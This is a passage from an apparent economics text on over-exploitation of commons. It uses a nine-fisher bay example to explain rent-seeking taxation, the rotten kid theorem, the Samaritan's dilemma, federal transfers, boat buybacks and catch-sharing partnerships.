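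As evidence of bargaining, Piketty and colleagues report that cuts in top tax rates went with a larger pre-tax income share for the top 1 per cent, but not with faster growth. American chief executives were also more likely to be paid for good luck when top rates were low. These patterns fit the bargaining account but do not establish how much of top pay comes from bargaining, and the 83 per cent rate depends on that share. Models that also include the effect of taxes on education and new ideas give much lower rates.

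The argument also needs an assumption that fails in a fishery. Rothschild and Scheuer (2015) point out in *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking* that bargaining in this model takes the same amount from everyone else, whatever they do. But an extra boat in the bay lowers the daily earnings of every other boat, which makes fishing less attractive relative to other work. A tax that removes the boat makes fishing more attractive again.

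### One tax on two activities

Rothschild and Scheuer define rent-seeking as any activity that pays a person more than it adds to total output. Fishing in an overcrowded bay fits the definition. In their simplest model, identical people divide their effort between rent-seeking and productive work, which pays exactly what it adds to output.

Pay per unit of effort may fall in both activities as total extraction rises. Let x be the percentage fall in extraction pay when total extraction rises by 1 per cent, and p the percentage fall in productive pay. Let s be the share of all income that comes from extraction. A 1 per cent rise in extraction then costs other people x per cent of extraction income and p per cent of productive income. Dividing this loss by what the extra extraction earns gives the rate at which a government should tax extraction income if it could tax it separately:

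corrective rate = x + p × (1 − s)/s.

In the bay, fishing harms only other fishers, so p is zero. At the efficient level of 60 boat-days, a 1 per cent increase in effort (0.6 of a boat-day) lowers revenue per boat-day by 0.75 per cent, from 80 to 79.4. The corrective rate is therefore 75 per cent of revenue if there are many small fishers. For nine fishers it is about 73 per cent, as with the tax on revenue, because each already bears part of the damage.

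If the government can tax only total income, the natural guess is to multiply the corrective rate by s. Where a tenth of income comes from extraction and the corrective rate is 100 per cent, that would mean an income tax of 10 per cent. But the guess leaves out how people shift between the two activities once extraction has fallen. Rothschild and Scheuer show that the best rate is

s × corrective rate/(1 + (1 − s) × σ × (x − p)),

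where σ measures how readily people switch effort when one activity starts to pay better than the other.

Suppose extraction mainly harms other extractors, so that x is larger than p. The tax makes everyone work a little less at both extraction and productive work. With fewer boats fishing, pay per boat-day rises, and some people move from productive work back into fishing. This undoes part of the benefit, so the best rate is below the natural guess. In the example with a guess of 10 per cent, where people compete for a fixed sum of money and harm nobody else, the best rate is only about 5 per cent if σ is 1.

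The shift goes the other way when extraction mainly harms productive work, as when loggers strip a hillside and floods ruin the farms below. Less logging makes farming pay better, which draws more people out of logging. The best income tax is then higher than the natural guess.

The size of the gap depends on σ. If extraction brings in half of all income and the corrective rate is 50 per cent, the natural guess for the best income tax rate is 25 per cent. When σ is 0.5, the best rate is 22 per cent if only extractors suffer and 29 per cent if only productive workers do. If only extractors suffer, the best rate falls to 7 per cent when σ is 10 and approaches zero as σ grows without limit, even though half of all income comes from extraction, which pays twice what it adds to output.

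The bay comes close to this limit if anyone may fish and everyone can earn 20 a day ashore. Fishing effort then stays at the open-access level of 120 boat-days whatever the income tax rate. As long as some people still work ashore, the tax reduces only the hours worked there.

### Taxing only the richest extractors

Even if everyone at the top lived by extraction, a high top rate of income tax would not necessarily be the best policy. Rothschild and Scheuer show this with a model in which two groups compete for a fixed sum. Members of one group can only extract, and they are good enough at it to earn more than the other group, whose members can either extract or do productive work. Extraction adds nothing to output in this model, so a separate tax on it should be 100 per cent. But the best income tax can be zero for both groups, even though the tax office could easily identify the high earners.

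If a tax leads the high earners to extract less, each remaining unit of extraction pays more. People in the other group then move from productive work into extraction until the two activities pay the same again. Total extraction returns to its old level, and output falls by exactly the income that the high earners gave up. In an earlier version of the paper, Rothschild and Scheuer (2011) found that the best top tax rates can stay modest even if all high earners are unproductive and the government strongly favours redistribution.

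The zero rate depends on there being replacements who earn just as much elsewhere and can start extracting at once. If newcomers lack the skills, boats or licences they need, the places high earners leave stay partly empty, so taxing high earners does more good.

### How far the best rate can move

To see whether these effects matter in practice, Rothschild and Scheuer fitted a fuller model, in which people differ in skill, to American wage data from 2014. For illustration, they treated finance and law as rent-seeking and everything else as productive. They took their estimates of the harm from *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2015). Finance and law earned 6.4 per cent of all income and cost other people the equivalent of 1.6 per cent of all income, so each dollar earned there added 75 cents to output. That implies a corrective tax rate of 25 per cent.

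They then kept the total harm the same and changed only who bore it. The table gives the best top income tax rate when the government cares only about total income and effort, not equality. It also includes their results for harm twice as large.

| Who bears the harm | Best top rate, corrective rate 25% | Best top rate, corrective rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only rent-seekers | 15.9% | 23.7% |
| Rent-seekers' pay falls twice as much | 18.8% | 29.2% |
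| Both kinds of pay fall equally | 26.4% | 50.6% |
| Productive workers' pay falls twice as much | 29.6% | 58.2% |
| Only productive workers | 31.0% | 62.3% |

The same total harm can thus justify a top rate of 16 per cent or 31 per cent, depending on who bears it. For finance and law, economists know little about who bears the harm, and even its total is uncertain. The estimate for finance is based on the fees that investors pay to fund managers who try to beat the market, and the estimate for law comes from comparing countries with more and fewer lawyers. Fisheries are easier to place in the table. Most of the harm falls on other people who fish, so fisheries belong near the top, where the income tax is weakest, although the table's percentages do not apply to fishing.

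A preference for equality can raise or lower the part of the top tax rate that corrects for over-exploitation, depending on who bears the harm. When only rent-seekers bear it, the preference lowers the corrective part from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent, because crowding holds down the pay of high-earning rent-seekers and a tax that reduces crowding raises their pay. When only productive workers bear the harm, the preference raises the corrective part from 31 to 34.4 per cent. In both cases, the government would add a further tax for redistribution.

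### When fishing is a calling

Lockwood and colleagues study a slower response to taxes, the choice of profession. People in their model weigh pay against how much they like the work. A higher tax rate narrows the gap in take-home pay between a banker and a teacher, so more people who would enjoy teaching choose to teach. The researchers sorted American workers into twelve occupations and gathered estimates of how much each occupation helps or harms the rest of the economy. The estimates suggest that research and teaching are hugely beneficial and that finance and law are harmful.

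The best income tax in this model has a top rate of 37 per cent and slightly negative rates on income below $100,000. The case for it doesn't depend on a preference for equality, because its only purpose is to move people into more useful work. But it moves very few people. Compared with no income tax, it reduces the share of skilled workers in finance from 5.7 to 5.3 per cent and raises the share in research from 5.9 to 6.2 per cent.

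The top rate falls to 27.5 per cent if the harm from finance stays within finance, a change in the same direction as Rothschild and Scheuer found. It falls to about 12 per cent if people's talents suit them to particular professions, because top earners then have more to lose by switching.

An income tax can worsen over-exploitation of a commons because it moves people towards jobs they like that pay less, and fishing may be one of them. Suppose people enjoy fishing enough to accept 5 a day less than they would earn ashore. Under open access and without a tax, they keep joining until a boat-day earns 15, which happens at 125 boat-days. A 50 per cent income tax halves the take-home pay they give up by fishing but does not reduce their enjoyment, so they now accept 10 a day less before tax. Effort rises to 130 boat-days, and the stock falls from 11 to 7 per cent of its unfished size. If people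 instead demanded 5 a day extra because fishing was unpleasant or dangerous, the same tax would cut effort from 115 to 110 boat-days.

### One tool for each problem

Economists usually advise correcting each problem with the tool that acts on it most directly. They call this the principle of targeting, and Rothschild and Scheuer cite Avinash Dixit's 1985 work for it. In a fishery, it means charging for boat-days or catch to deal with the external cost, and using an income tax to deal with inequality. A separate tax on extraction makes it less attractive relative to other work, whereas an income tax makes all work less attractive. Rothschild and Scheuer show that if a government could add a separate tax on extraction income, it should set that tax at the full corrective rate, no matter who bore the harm.

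Targeting the tax at fishing also changes Okun's trade-off between equality and efficiency. A tax that reduced fishing in the bay to the efficient level would raise the joint profit and leave more money to share out. An income tax that discourages shore work but not fishing causes the usual efficiency loss without reducing over-fishing.

Lockwood and colleagues tried to estimate the benefit of targeting. Their best income tax raises welfare by 1.2 per cent compared with no income tax. Adding a subsidy for research raises the gain to 37 per cent in one version of the model and nearly 100 per cent in another. These figures are too sensitive to the assumptions to guide policy, as the researchers warn, and they come from rewarding a helpful profession rather than taxing a harmful one. Still, in both versions the targeted subsidy adds far more to welfare than the income tax does alone.

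Separate taxes have their own problems. People may relabel their income to escape them, industries may lobby for lower rates, and officials have to judge whose work is useful. Rothschild and Scheuer take these problems seriously because a lawyer may do both valuable and wasteful work in the same week, and it can take a trial to tell which is which. The problems are smaller in fishing, because a government that can audit a fisher's income can usually also count his boats or weigh his catch at the harbour. A government that can't see the boats will probably miss much of the income too.

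Where a separate tax is impossible, a low income tax is usually better than none. In Rothschild and Scheuer's model of identical people, the best rate is above zero except in the extreme case where people switch freely to whichever activity pays more. The tax helps most when extraction makes up much of the income it covers, when the harm falls on people outside the activity, and when those who stop extracting would rather rest than take other taxed work.

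A high rate can do more damage than the problem it is meant to correct. Lockwood and colleagues compared past American tax schedules with no income tax, again ignoring any benefit from greater equality. A flat 30 per cent tax, their approximation of the 2005 system, raised welfare by 0.4 per cent, while the much steeper rates of 1980 lowered it by 0.8 per cent.

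## Do people take less or more when they expect a later transfer?

People know a tax rate before they act, but many transfers follow no set rule. Parents help the child who has run short of money, and governments rescue regions and industries in trouble, often without having fixed an amount beforehand. People may still expect the money and act differently because of it.

Two well-known results in economics point in opposite directions. Gary Becker argued that even selfish people will do what is best for the whole family if a generous member will share out money afterwards. James Buchanan argued that people who expect help will let themselves need it. Applied to a fishery, Becker's argument implies that expecting a later transfer would end over-fishing, while Buchanan's implies that it could make over-fishing worse.

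### The rotten kid theorem

*A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker, 1974) considers a family whose head cares enough about the others to give them all money. If income shifts from one member to another, the head adjusts her gifts so that everyone consumes the same as before. A selfish child therefore gains only if the family as a whole becomes richer. Becker called this the rotten kid theorem.

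Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, sets out the order of moves:

1. Each family member decides what to do. Their decisions determine everyone's own income and the family's total.
2. The head sees these incomes and hands out money until she reaches the division she likes best.

Each child looks ahead to the second step. If the head gives every child more to spend whenever the total is higher, each child does best by making the total as high as possible.

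Suppose the nine fishers have a head who will equalise their profits at the end of the season. If all are fishing at the efficient level, one who increases his effort can still raise his own profit before sharing from 400 to 1,111, but joint profit falls from 3,600 to 2,889, leaving him with only 321 after sharing. Every fisher therefore wants to maximise joint profit, and total effort falls to 60 boat-days. A 100 per cent tax shared equally has the same effect, but the head doesn't need to announce a rate as long as the fishers are sure she will equalise profits.

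In the version of the bay where one fisher has a cost of 4 and the other eight have a cost of 22, each fisher received 176 when equal sharing came as a surprise. If the fishers are certain the sharing will happen, the eight do best to stay ashore while the low-cost fisher works 68 boat-days, and each of the nine receives 514.

The low-cost fisher would still rather have no head, because he earned 784 without one. Becker's head could not make him share, since she can only give money. Becker's theorem therefore requires her to be rich enough to give something to everyone, whatever they do. Suppose she wants herself and nine identical fishers to end up with equal incomes. A fisher can make 1,111 by over-fishing, so he can do without her gift if an equal share is worth less than that. To bring everyone's share up to 1,111, she needs about 7,500 of her own, more than twice what the whole bay can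 yield. A village does not need such a fortune if it can force the fishers to pool their profits, which amounts to taxing them.

The children's shares must also grow with the total. In economists' terms, each child's welfare must be a "normal good" for the head, meaning that she buys more of it as she gets richer. If she instead brought every fisher to exactly 150 and spent the rest on a school, no fisher would gain from a larger joint profit, so none would have a selfish reason to protect the bay.

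### The Samaritan's dilemma

Buchanan described the opposite problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay that the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. A Samaritan wants to help someone who could do more to help himself. In *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, Sescon gives Buchanan's ranking of the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell lists the Samaritan's ranking first.

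| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, and the recipient prefers to work less if she helps. Buchanan called this the active dilemma. Sescon shows that changing the order of moves does not resolve it, because the Samaritan helps and the recipient works less whoever moves first.

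She could do better by threatening to refuse help unless he works. But once he has failed to work, she gets 1 by refusing and 3 by helping, so he has little reason to believe the threat. According to a ProMarket account of his essay, Buchanan thought that carrying out the threat took a kind of courage that people in modern societies had lost. One way around this is to give the decision to an agent who must follow rules set in advance.

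In Buchanan's passive dilemma, the Samaritan wants to help only if the recipient is not coping. Here the order of moves does matter. If she sets her gift first and sticks to it, he alone bears the result of how much he then works. If he moves first, he can work less, become needier and collect more. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, shows that the Samaritan can get the outcome she likes best by moving first but never by moving last, whereas the household head in Becker's model needs to move last.

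A fisher who worked less would benefit the stock, but the dilemma becomes dangerous in a fishery when help depends on how bad the fishing has become. Suppose a government unwilling to let fishing incomes collapse makes up part of the fall in daily takings that depletion causes. In the bay, takings per boat-day fall by E when total effort is E. If the government pays a share r of that fall, a boat-day earns a profit of 120 − (1 − r) × E, and the nine fishers' total effort rises from 108 to 108/(1 − r).

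| Share of the fall made up | Total effort | Stock left | Joint profit from fishing | Relief paid | Income per fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 108 | 23% | 1,296 | 0 | 144 |
| 5% | 114 | 19% | 718 | 646 | 152 |
| 10% | 120 | 14% | 0 | 1,440 | 160 |
| 20% | 135 | 4% | −2,025 | 3,645 | 180 |

When relief makes up only a tenth of the fall, the nine fishers exhaust the bay's profit as thoroughly as open access would, even though no newcomers join them. The government pays out 1,440, and the fishers end up 144 better off in total. The other 1,296 replaces profit they would have earned from fishing if they had not expected relief.

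Help does not always reduce the recipient's effort. In Sescon's example, a farmer who receives more food than he needs cuts his working day from four hours to two, but if he has spare land and receives a tractor and some training, he works eight hours. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces effort, and looked for both patterns in data on Philippine households. Gifts and remittances were generally associated with shorter working hours, but with longer hours among people who already worked long hours.

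On a commons, help that encourages effort may do more harm than help that doesn't. A fisher who receives a bigger engine has a reason to go out more often, which leaves fewer fish for the others.

### When time off matters too

*A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) showed that Becker's theorem can fail when children care about what they do as well as the money they get. The standard example is a child who values leisure.

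Suppose two brothers each have 30 days and earn 1 for every day they work. Each brother's wellbeing is his spending money multiplied by his days off, because he enjoys money more when he has time to spend it. If each keeps his own earnings, each works 15 days, takes 15 off and has a wellbeing of 225.

Now suppose a parent pools the earnings and divides them, caring about both sons but also considering who benefits more from the money. If she maximises the sum of the square roots of their wellbeing, she divides the money in proportion to their days off. If one brother then takes 20 days off instead of 15, the family's income falls from 30 to 25, but his own allowance falls only from 15 to about 14.3. His wellbeing rises to 286 and his brother's falls to 161. His brother has the same incentive, so they end up taking 22½ days off each, with a wellbeing of 169 each, which is lower than if they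 had kept their own earnings.

The theorem fails here because a son can change how much good a dollar does him, and so attract more of the parent's money. Bergstrom worked out what would rule this out. Take any set of actions the children might choose, and draw all the combinations of wellbeing that the head could reach by moving money among them. The outer edges of these drawings must be parallel straight lines, so that one set of actions can be better or worse than another for the family but cannot tilt the line in one child's favour. He called this conditional transferable utility. It requires each child's wellbeing to take the form

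A × money + B,

where A and B may both depend on what everyone in the family does. B can differ from child to child, but A must be the same for all of them. In the brothers' case, A is each brother's own days off, so it differs as soon as one of them takes more time off than the other.

The nine fishers pass the test if each day at sea costs them a fixed 20 in time and fuel, and the head takes that cost into account. A is then 1 for everyone, and B is minus 20 for each boat-day worked. If the head equalised their takings but ignored their costs, their incentives would be different.

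Bergstrom notes that the theorem can also fail when a child chooses between spending now and saving. The child may spend too much now if he expects his parents to make up the difference later. Fish left in the sea are a form of saving, so fishers who expect a later transfer face the same temptation to take too much now. The theorem can also fail when families face all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to move house.

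Gugl and Leroux (2015), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*, show that the theorem can still hold when an extra dollar means less to a child who already has plenty. But the head must also prefer to shift some of her help to the other children when one child becomes more expensive to help. A head who adds up the children's welfare, with extra weight on the worst off, can meet this requirement.

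### Children who pay for something shared

Protecting a fish stock benefits everyone who fishes it, so Cornes and Silva's (1999) result on shared benefits in *Rotten Kids, Purity and Perfection* seems especially relevant. They studied families in which each child contributes to a pure public good, which all of them enjoy in full no matter who paid for it. The head of the family then redistributes the children's remaining money. They found that if every child contributes something, the family ends up with an efficient amount of the public good, even if the children's preferences fail Bergstrom's test.

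Chiappori and Werning (2002), in *Comment on “Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection”*, replied that this condition almost never holds. After the head has redistributed, each child's wellbeing depends only on the total contributed, so each child has a favourite total. There is generally no reason for two children to share the same one. The child who wants more tops up the contributions to his favourite level, and the other gives nothing.

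In one of their examples, two children have 42 each, and the head of the family will divide equally between them whatever they do not contribute to a public good. On a logarithmic scale, one child values the public good as much as private spending, and the other values it half as much. The first child prefers a total contribution of 42, the second prefers 28, and the head prefers 36. The first child contributes all his money and the second contributes none, so the family spends too much on the public good. The first child contributes this much because the head's sharing makes his sibling bear half the cost.

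If the children have the same preferences and the head treats them alike, their favourite totals agree and Cornes and Silva's result holds. Chiappori and Werning found other cases where it holds, but these depend on a coincidence between the children's tastes and the weight the head gives each child. Small differences may do only limited damage. Cremer and Roeder (2013) found that the outcome for spouses is nearly efficient when their wages are similar but not equal.

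The bay has the same weakness. Suppose the head equalises profits, but some fishers also enjoy having plenty of fish in the water. Those fishers might favour a total of 50 boat-days, while the rest, who care less about the stock, favour 60. The total settles at 60 because those who want more fishing can keep adding days, and the others can't offset this once they have cut their own days to zero.

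Even when all nine agree on a total of 60 boat-days, that doesn't determine who does the fishing. Each could work 6⅔ boat-days, or one could work all 60 while the others stayed ashore, and in either case nobody would gain by changing his effort alone. Cornes and Silva acknowledged that their own model has multiple equilibria of this kind.

### Whether to give first or last

Becker did not discuss the order of moves. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that it matters, citing *King Lear*, in which the king hands his kingdom to two of his daughters while he still needs their kindness. On this view, a parent who wants good behaviour should keep something to give at the end. Buchanan's passive Samaritan should instead settle her gift at the start.

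Dijkstra reconciled the two with a separate condition for each order of moves. An altruist can get the outcome she likes best by moving first only if each selfish person's action, at that outcome, has no net effect on anyone else. Each recipient then bears the full consequences of his choice, and her fixed gift does not distort it. She can get that outcome by moving last only if the recipients cannot manipulate what it costs her to make them better off. They cannot do so when only money matters, because giving a recipient another dollar always costs her a dollar. When leisure also matters, a recipient can lower that cost by working and earning less, since each dollar she gives then does him more good.

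By these tests, someone who wants to protect the bay should not fix her gifts in advance and then let the fishers choose how much to fish, because each boat-day reduces everyone else's catch. Deciding her gifts after they have fished works if the fishers care only about profit. If they also value their time the way the two brothers did, neither order generally works, and she needs another tool, such as a payment that depends on what each fisher does. Dijkstra allows for such payments when the altruist moves first.

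### Regions that expect help from the centre

The same reasoning applies to a government that cares about the welfare of people who act in their own interest. Economists have studied this most in federations, where the central government takes the role of the head of the family and the regions take the role of the children. They call it decentralised leadership when the regions set their policies first and the centre responds. Silva (2016), in *Decentralized Leadership*, gives the example of British Columbia and Alberta, which introduced carbon taxes without waiting for a national policy.

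Caplan, Cornes and Silva (2000), in *Pure Public Goods and Income Redistribution in a Federation with Decentralized Leadership*, studied regions that contribute to a pure public good before the central government redistributes income between them. Cutting greenhouse gases is such a good, so the model applies to one of the largest commons. Without redistribution, a region would cut too little because most of the benefit goes to other regions. If it knows that the government will even out incomes afterwards, it can expect to share in the other regions' gains and have them share in its costs. Caplan and colleagues found that the regions then generally contribute the efficient amount, even when workers can move between them.

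Chiappori and Werning's objection also applies here, so this result is most convincing when the regions have similar preferences. The result also depends on what else the regions buy. In Silva's model they also provide local services, and the same income sharing that leads them to do more for the climate leads them to overspend on those services. Suppose one of two equally populous regions can build a swimming pool for 10 million that its residents value at 6 million. Once the centre has evened out incomes, the region bears only 5 million of the cost, so it builds the pool. The other region does the same, and each in effect pays 10 million for a pool worth 6 million to its residents.

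Silva's remedy is a second set of transfers, reserved for local services, that evens out those services too. A region that spends more on its pool then loses half of the extra spending to its neighbour. Because it bears half the cost and gets half the benefit, the pool is no longer worth building.

Results can change again when the centre evens out public services instead of private incomes. Koethenbuerger (2006), in *Ex-Post Redistribution in a Federation*, analyses two states that set their taxes first and then receive or pay transfers. Suppose they spend the money on cleaning a shared river, and half the benefit of each state's spending reaches the other. A state that raises more tax looks richer, which reduces its transfer. But its spending also helps its neighbour, which then needs less from the centre, and this raises the transfer. The increase makes the state take some account of the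 benefit to its neighbour, while the reduction gives it a new reason to tax and spend less.

In one of Koethenbuerger's examples, the new distortion is the stronger of the two. If the states are identical and people value private spending and a clean river equally, on a logarithmic scale, the efficient policy is to spend half of all income on the river. Without transfers, the states spend 40 per cent. If they expect transfers, they spend only a third, because a state that would have kept a full dollar's worth of clean-up from each extra dollar now keeps 75 cents' worth. In another example, where the two states have different preferences, the transfers lead one state to take full account of the benefit to its neighbour but leave the other with no reason to raise taxes at all.

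Expecting a transfer can lead the same state to spend too little or too much, depending on which part of its budget it can commit to. If states fix their spending first and let taxes adjust later, the transfers spread the cost of a state's spending instead of its revenue, and states tend to spend too much.

Koethenbuerger proposes a grant tied to each state's tax effort, which the centre announces before the states choose. Caplan and Silva (2004) likewise found in *Impure Public Goods, Imperfect Labor Mobility, and Matching Grants in a Federation* that regions can behave efficiently if the centre adds matching grants to its redistribution, when only part of the benefit crosses the border.

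Koethenbuerger cites evidence that governments respond to the money they expect. Swedish municipalities that expected a bailout built up 6 to 10 per cent more debt, and Russian cities cut local taxes because higher revenue would have cost them transfers. These studies concern public finances, so they don't measure any effect on a natural resource. But they make it hard to assume that expected redistribution will produce the cooperative behaviour described in Becker's theorem.

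### Boats that owners expect to sell to the government

Governments often try to reduce overfishing by buying boats or licences from their owners and retiring them. Munro and Sumaila (2002), in *The impact of subsidies upon fisheries management and sustainability*, discuss these buybacks among other subsidies, and estimated that all fishing subsidies in the North Atlantic totalled 2.0 to 2.5 billion US dollars a year. Many people regard buybacks as the useful kind of subsidy because they pay to reduce the number of boats.

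A common criticism of buybacks is that new boats gradually replace the retired ones. *Buybacks in Fisheries*, from the IATTC, the commission that manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, explains why. Retiring boats makes fishing more profitable for those that remain, and the higher profit attracts new investment unless use rights or taxes restrain it. This can happen even if nobody expected the buyback.

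Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, extended the criticism by considering owners who expect the buyback. Suppose a boat costs 1,000 to build and will earn 950 above its running costs over its life, so nobody would build it. If an investor thinks there is an even chance that the government will one day pay 200 more for the boat than its remaining earnings are worth, the boat's expected value rises to 1,050, and he builds it. The boat then competes for fish until the government buys it. An owner has a similar reason to keep an idle licence he might otherwise have given up, and a charity that buys out permits could create the same expectation.

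A government could try to avoid this by declaring that it will never buy boats again, but investors may not believe it, because another buyback will look attractive once the fleet is too large. Economists call this a time-consistency problem because the policy that is best to announce in advance is not the one the government will want to follow later. Buchanan's Samaritan faces the same problem when she threatens to withhold help.

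Clark, Munro and colleagues, in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, asked whether it would help to combine buybacks with tradable quotas, which are rights to a set share of the permitted catch that fishers can buy and sell. They concluded that governments cannot rely on quotas to remove the problem completely and may need taxes as well. A tax makes building an extra boat less attractive from the start, whatever its owner expects to receive from a later buyback.

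### When the shared budget is the commons

Becker's theorem also assumes that the head of the family decides the division herself. In politics, the people who expect money can often influence who gets it. They may then draw too much from the common fund, as fishers can overfish an open bay.

In *The Voracity Effect*, Lane and Tornell (1999) modelled a country with weak institutions and several powerful groups. Each group can use the government budget to obtain transfers for itself, which in effect gives all of them open access to the country's capital. Lane and Tornell found that growth is slow and that a windfall, such as a rise in export prices, can make it slower. The windfall leads to a more than proportionate increase in transfers, which they named the voracity effect.

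A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose two groups share a fund that earns 10 per cent a year, and each can also put money in a private account that earns 6 per cent and that the other cannot touch. Leaving money in the fund is worthwhile only if it earns at least 6 per cent after the other group's withdrawals. The two options are equally good when each group withdraws 4 per cent of the fund a year. Together they withdraw 8 per cent, so the fund grows by 2 per cent a year.

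Now the fund's return rises to 12 per cent. Withdrawals rise too, until the fund again pays each group no more than its private account. If withdrawals had stayed the same, it would have been worth leaving more money in the fund. Instead, each group withdraws 6 per cent, so together they take the whole return and the fund stops growing. Withdrawals have risen by half, while the return has risen by only a fifth. Similarly, boats enter an open fishery until fishing pays no better than other work.

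Lane and Tornell also found that spreading power among more groups leads to faster growth and a weaker response to windfalls. In the calculation, each group compares the return on its private account with what the fund earns after the other groups' withdrawals, so those withdrawals must total 4 per cent however many groups there are. With three groups, each withdraws only 2 per cent, and the fund grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 2. If the fund's return rises to 12 per cent, growth falls to 3 per cent but does not stop. In the bay, by contrast, adding fishers always makes over-fishing worse.

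## What happens when users share the catch but not the work?

In some Japanese fisheries, the crews of several boats sell their catch together and divide the money equally, even if one crew caught far less. Each boat still pays many of its own costs. In most businesses this would lead to too little work, because a crew can take the night off, save its fuel and still collect its share. In an overfished bay, where crews already fish too much, this incentive to work less could help.

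Schott (2001) proposed using this temptation to manage common-pool resources, and Heintzelman, Salant and Schott (2008) analyzed the proposal fully in *Putting Free-Riding to Work*. It divides users into competing catch-sharing partnerships, whose members split their revenue equally but pay their own costs. The oil units and the Chignik cooperative shared profit, so their members all wanted to maximize joint profit, whereas each member of a catch-sharing partnership would rather let the other partners do the work.

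### Why partners fish less

Suppose a fisher belongs to a partnership of m members who together work G boat-days, out of E in the whole bay. If he works e of them himself, his income is

G × (140 − E)/m − 20 × e.

A little more fishing raises the partnership's revenue by 140 − E − G per boat-day. He receives one m-th of the increase and pays the full 20, so he stops when

140 − E − G = 20 × m.

For a fisher on his own, m is 1 and G equals e, which gives the old equilibrium of 12 boat-days each. Joining a partnership changes both sides of the equation, and both changes make him fish less.

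The left side changes because he now shares the harm he does to his partners. At the old equilibrium, a little more fishing earns a lone fisher 20 per boat-day, which equals its cost. If he has two partners who also work 12 boat-days each, the same extra fishing lowers their combined revenue by 24 per boat-day, so the partnership's revenue falls by 4. Heintzelman and colleagues call this the internalization effect.

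The right side changes because he gives away part of what he earns, which is the diversion-of-benefits effect. Even if his fishing did his partners no harm, he would give them two thirds of the extra 20 and still pay for the whole boat-day.

Each effect alone would reduce fishing. If partners shared their costs as well as their revenue, only the internalization effect would remain, and the three partnerships would behave like three fishers, working 90 boat-days in total. If each of the nine fishers instead gave two thirds of his revenue to people who do not fish, and received nothing from anyone, only the diversion effect would remain, and total effort would be 72 boat-days. When three partnerships of three share only the catch, both effects operate and total effort is 60 boat-days, the efficient level.

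Adding up the condition for all n partnerships gives the nine fishers' total effort:

E = (140 × n − 180)/(n + 1).

As long as every partnership does some fishing, the total amount of fishing depends on the number of partnerships, not on how the fishers are divided among them.

| Partnerships | Members in each | Total effort | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 108 | 1,296 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 76 | 3,344 |
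| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 33 | 2,889 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

When nine fishers form a single partnership, none of them fishes. The first boat-day would bring in almost 140, but the fisher who worked it would pay 20 and receive a share of less than 16.

With three partnerships, the benefit a fisher brings his partners equals the loss he causes the other fishers. At 60 boat-days, a little more fishing brings his partnership 60 per boat-day. He gets 20, which covers his cost, and his two partners share the other 40. The six fishers in the other partnerships lose 40 in total. His net gain therefore equals the whole bay's, which is zero at the efficient level.

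A charge of 53⅓ per boat-day on nine separate fishers would also cut effort to 60 boat-days, but they would pay the government 3,200 of their combined 3,600 profit and keep about 44 each, compared with 400 each in partnerships. Heintzelman and colleagues point out that users prefer partnerships to a tax unless the government returns all the money.

The fishers could also stay in one large pool if they shared only part of the catch. Heintzelman and colleagues analyse partnerships that divide some of their revenue according to effort. In the bay, each fisher would keep a quarter of his own revenue and put three quarters into a pool for all nine. This is the same as a 75 per cent tax on revenue that the government returns in equal shares, and it also leads to exactly 60 boat-days.

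### Choosing the number of partnerships

The best number of partnerships is

1 + (cost per boat-day) × (N − 1)/(revenue per boat-day at the efficient level).

For the nine fishers this is 1 + 20 × 8/80, or 3. A regulator using the formula does not have to count anyone's boat-days, since the partnerships divide only the money from the catch. But she has to know what a boat-day costs and what it would earn if the bay were fished efficiently, which may not have happened for decades.

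Choosing the wrong number of partnerships can sharply reduce profit, and the number that works well one year may need changing when fuel prices or boats change. Suppose higher fuel prices raise the cost of a boat-day from 20 to 40. The efficient level falls only from 60 boat-days to 50, but three partnerships cut their effort to 15, because each fisher now pays 40 per boat-day but keeps only a third of the proceeds. Joint profit is 1,275, about half of what the bay could yield. If better equipment instead lowered the cost to 2, the same partnerships would work about 100 boat-days, although the efficient level would be 69. A single partnership would come much closer to that level.

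Fishers with different costs may also disagree about how many partnerships to form. Members whose costs are so high that they leave the fishing to others want more partnerships than is efficient, because that makes the low-cost members work harder. The low-cost members want fewer partnerships.

### Keeping partners together

A fisher who leaves a partnership no longer has to share his catch, while the others go on holding back. If one of the nine fishers sets up alone, he works 44 boat-days once everyone has adjusted, and earns 1,936 instead of 400. The six fishers in the other partnerships drop from 400 to about 59 each. An outsider who entered the bay and fished alone would earn even more, 2,304. Partnerships therefore need something else, such as a limited number of licences, to keep newcomers out.

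To find out when the original members would stay, Heintzelman and colleagues assume that people produce more in a team than alone. In the bay, a fisher would have no reason to leave if fishing alone cost him at least 50 per boat-day, two and a half times the cost in a team. That gap is large for a small boat near the shore but realistic for whaling, which nobody can do alone. Contracts that stop former partners from competing also keep members from leaving, and the company of the other members may too. If a regulator could enforce membership, the partnerships would not need to hold together by themselves.

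Members might also move from one partnership to another. People in larger groups work less on average and earn less, so they would rather be in a smaller group. If every group has to accept whoever applies, the moves stop only when no two groups differ in size by more than one member. If groups can turn applicants away, their sizes may stay unequal.

Smaller partnerships can be a useful compromise when members are too tempted to leave larger ones. In an example with twelve users, Heintzelman and colleagues find that four partnerships would earn the maximum profit of 64, but that members would leave if working alone cost less than about two and a half times as much as working in a partnership. Six pairs remain stable when working alone costs a little under twice as much, and they earn 54, about three times what the twelve users would earn separately.

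### When firms use partnerships against their customers

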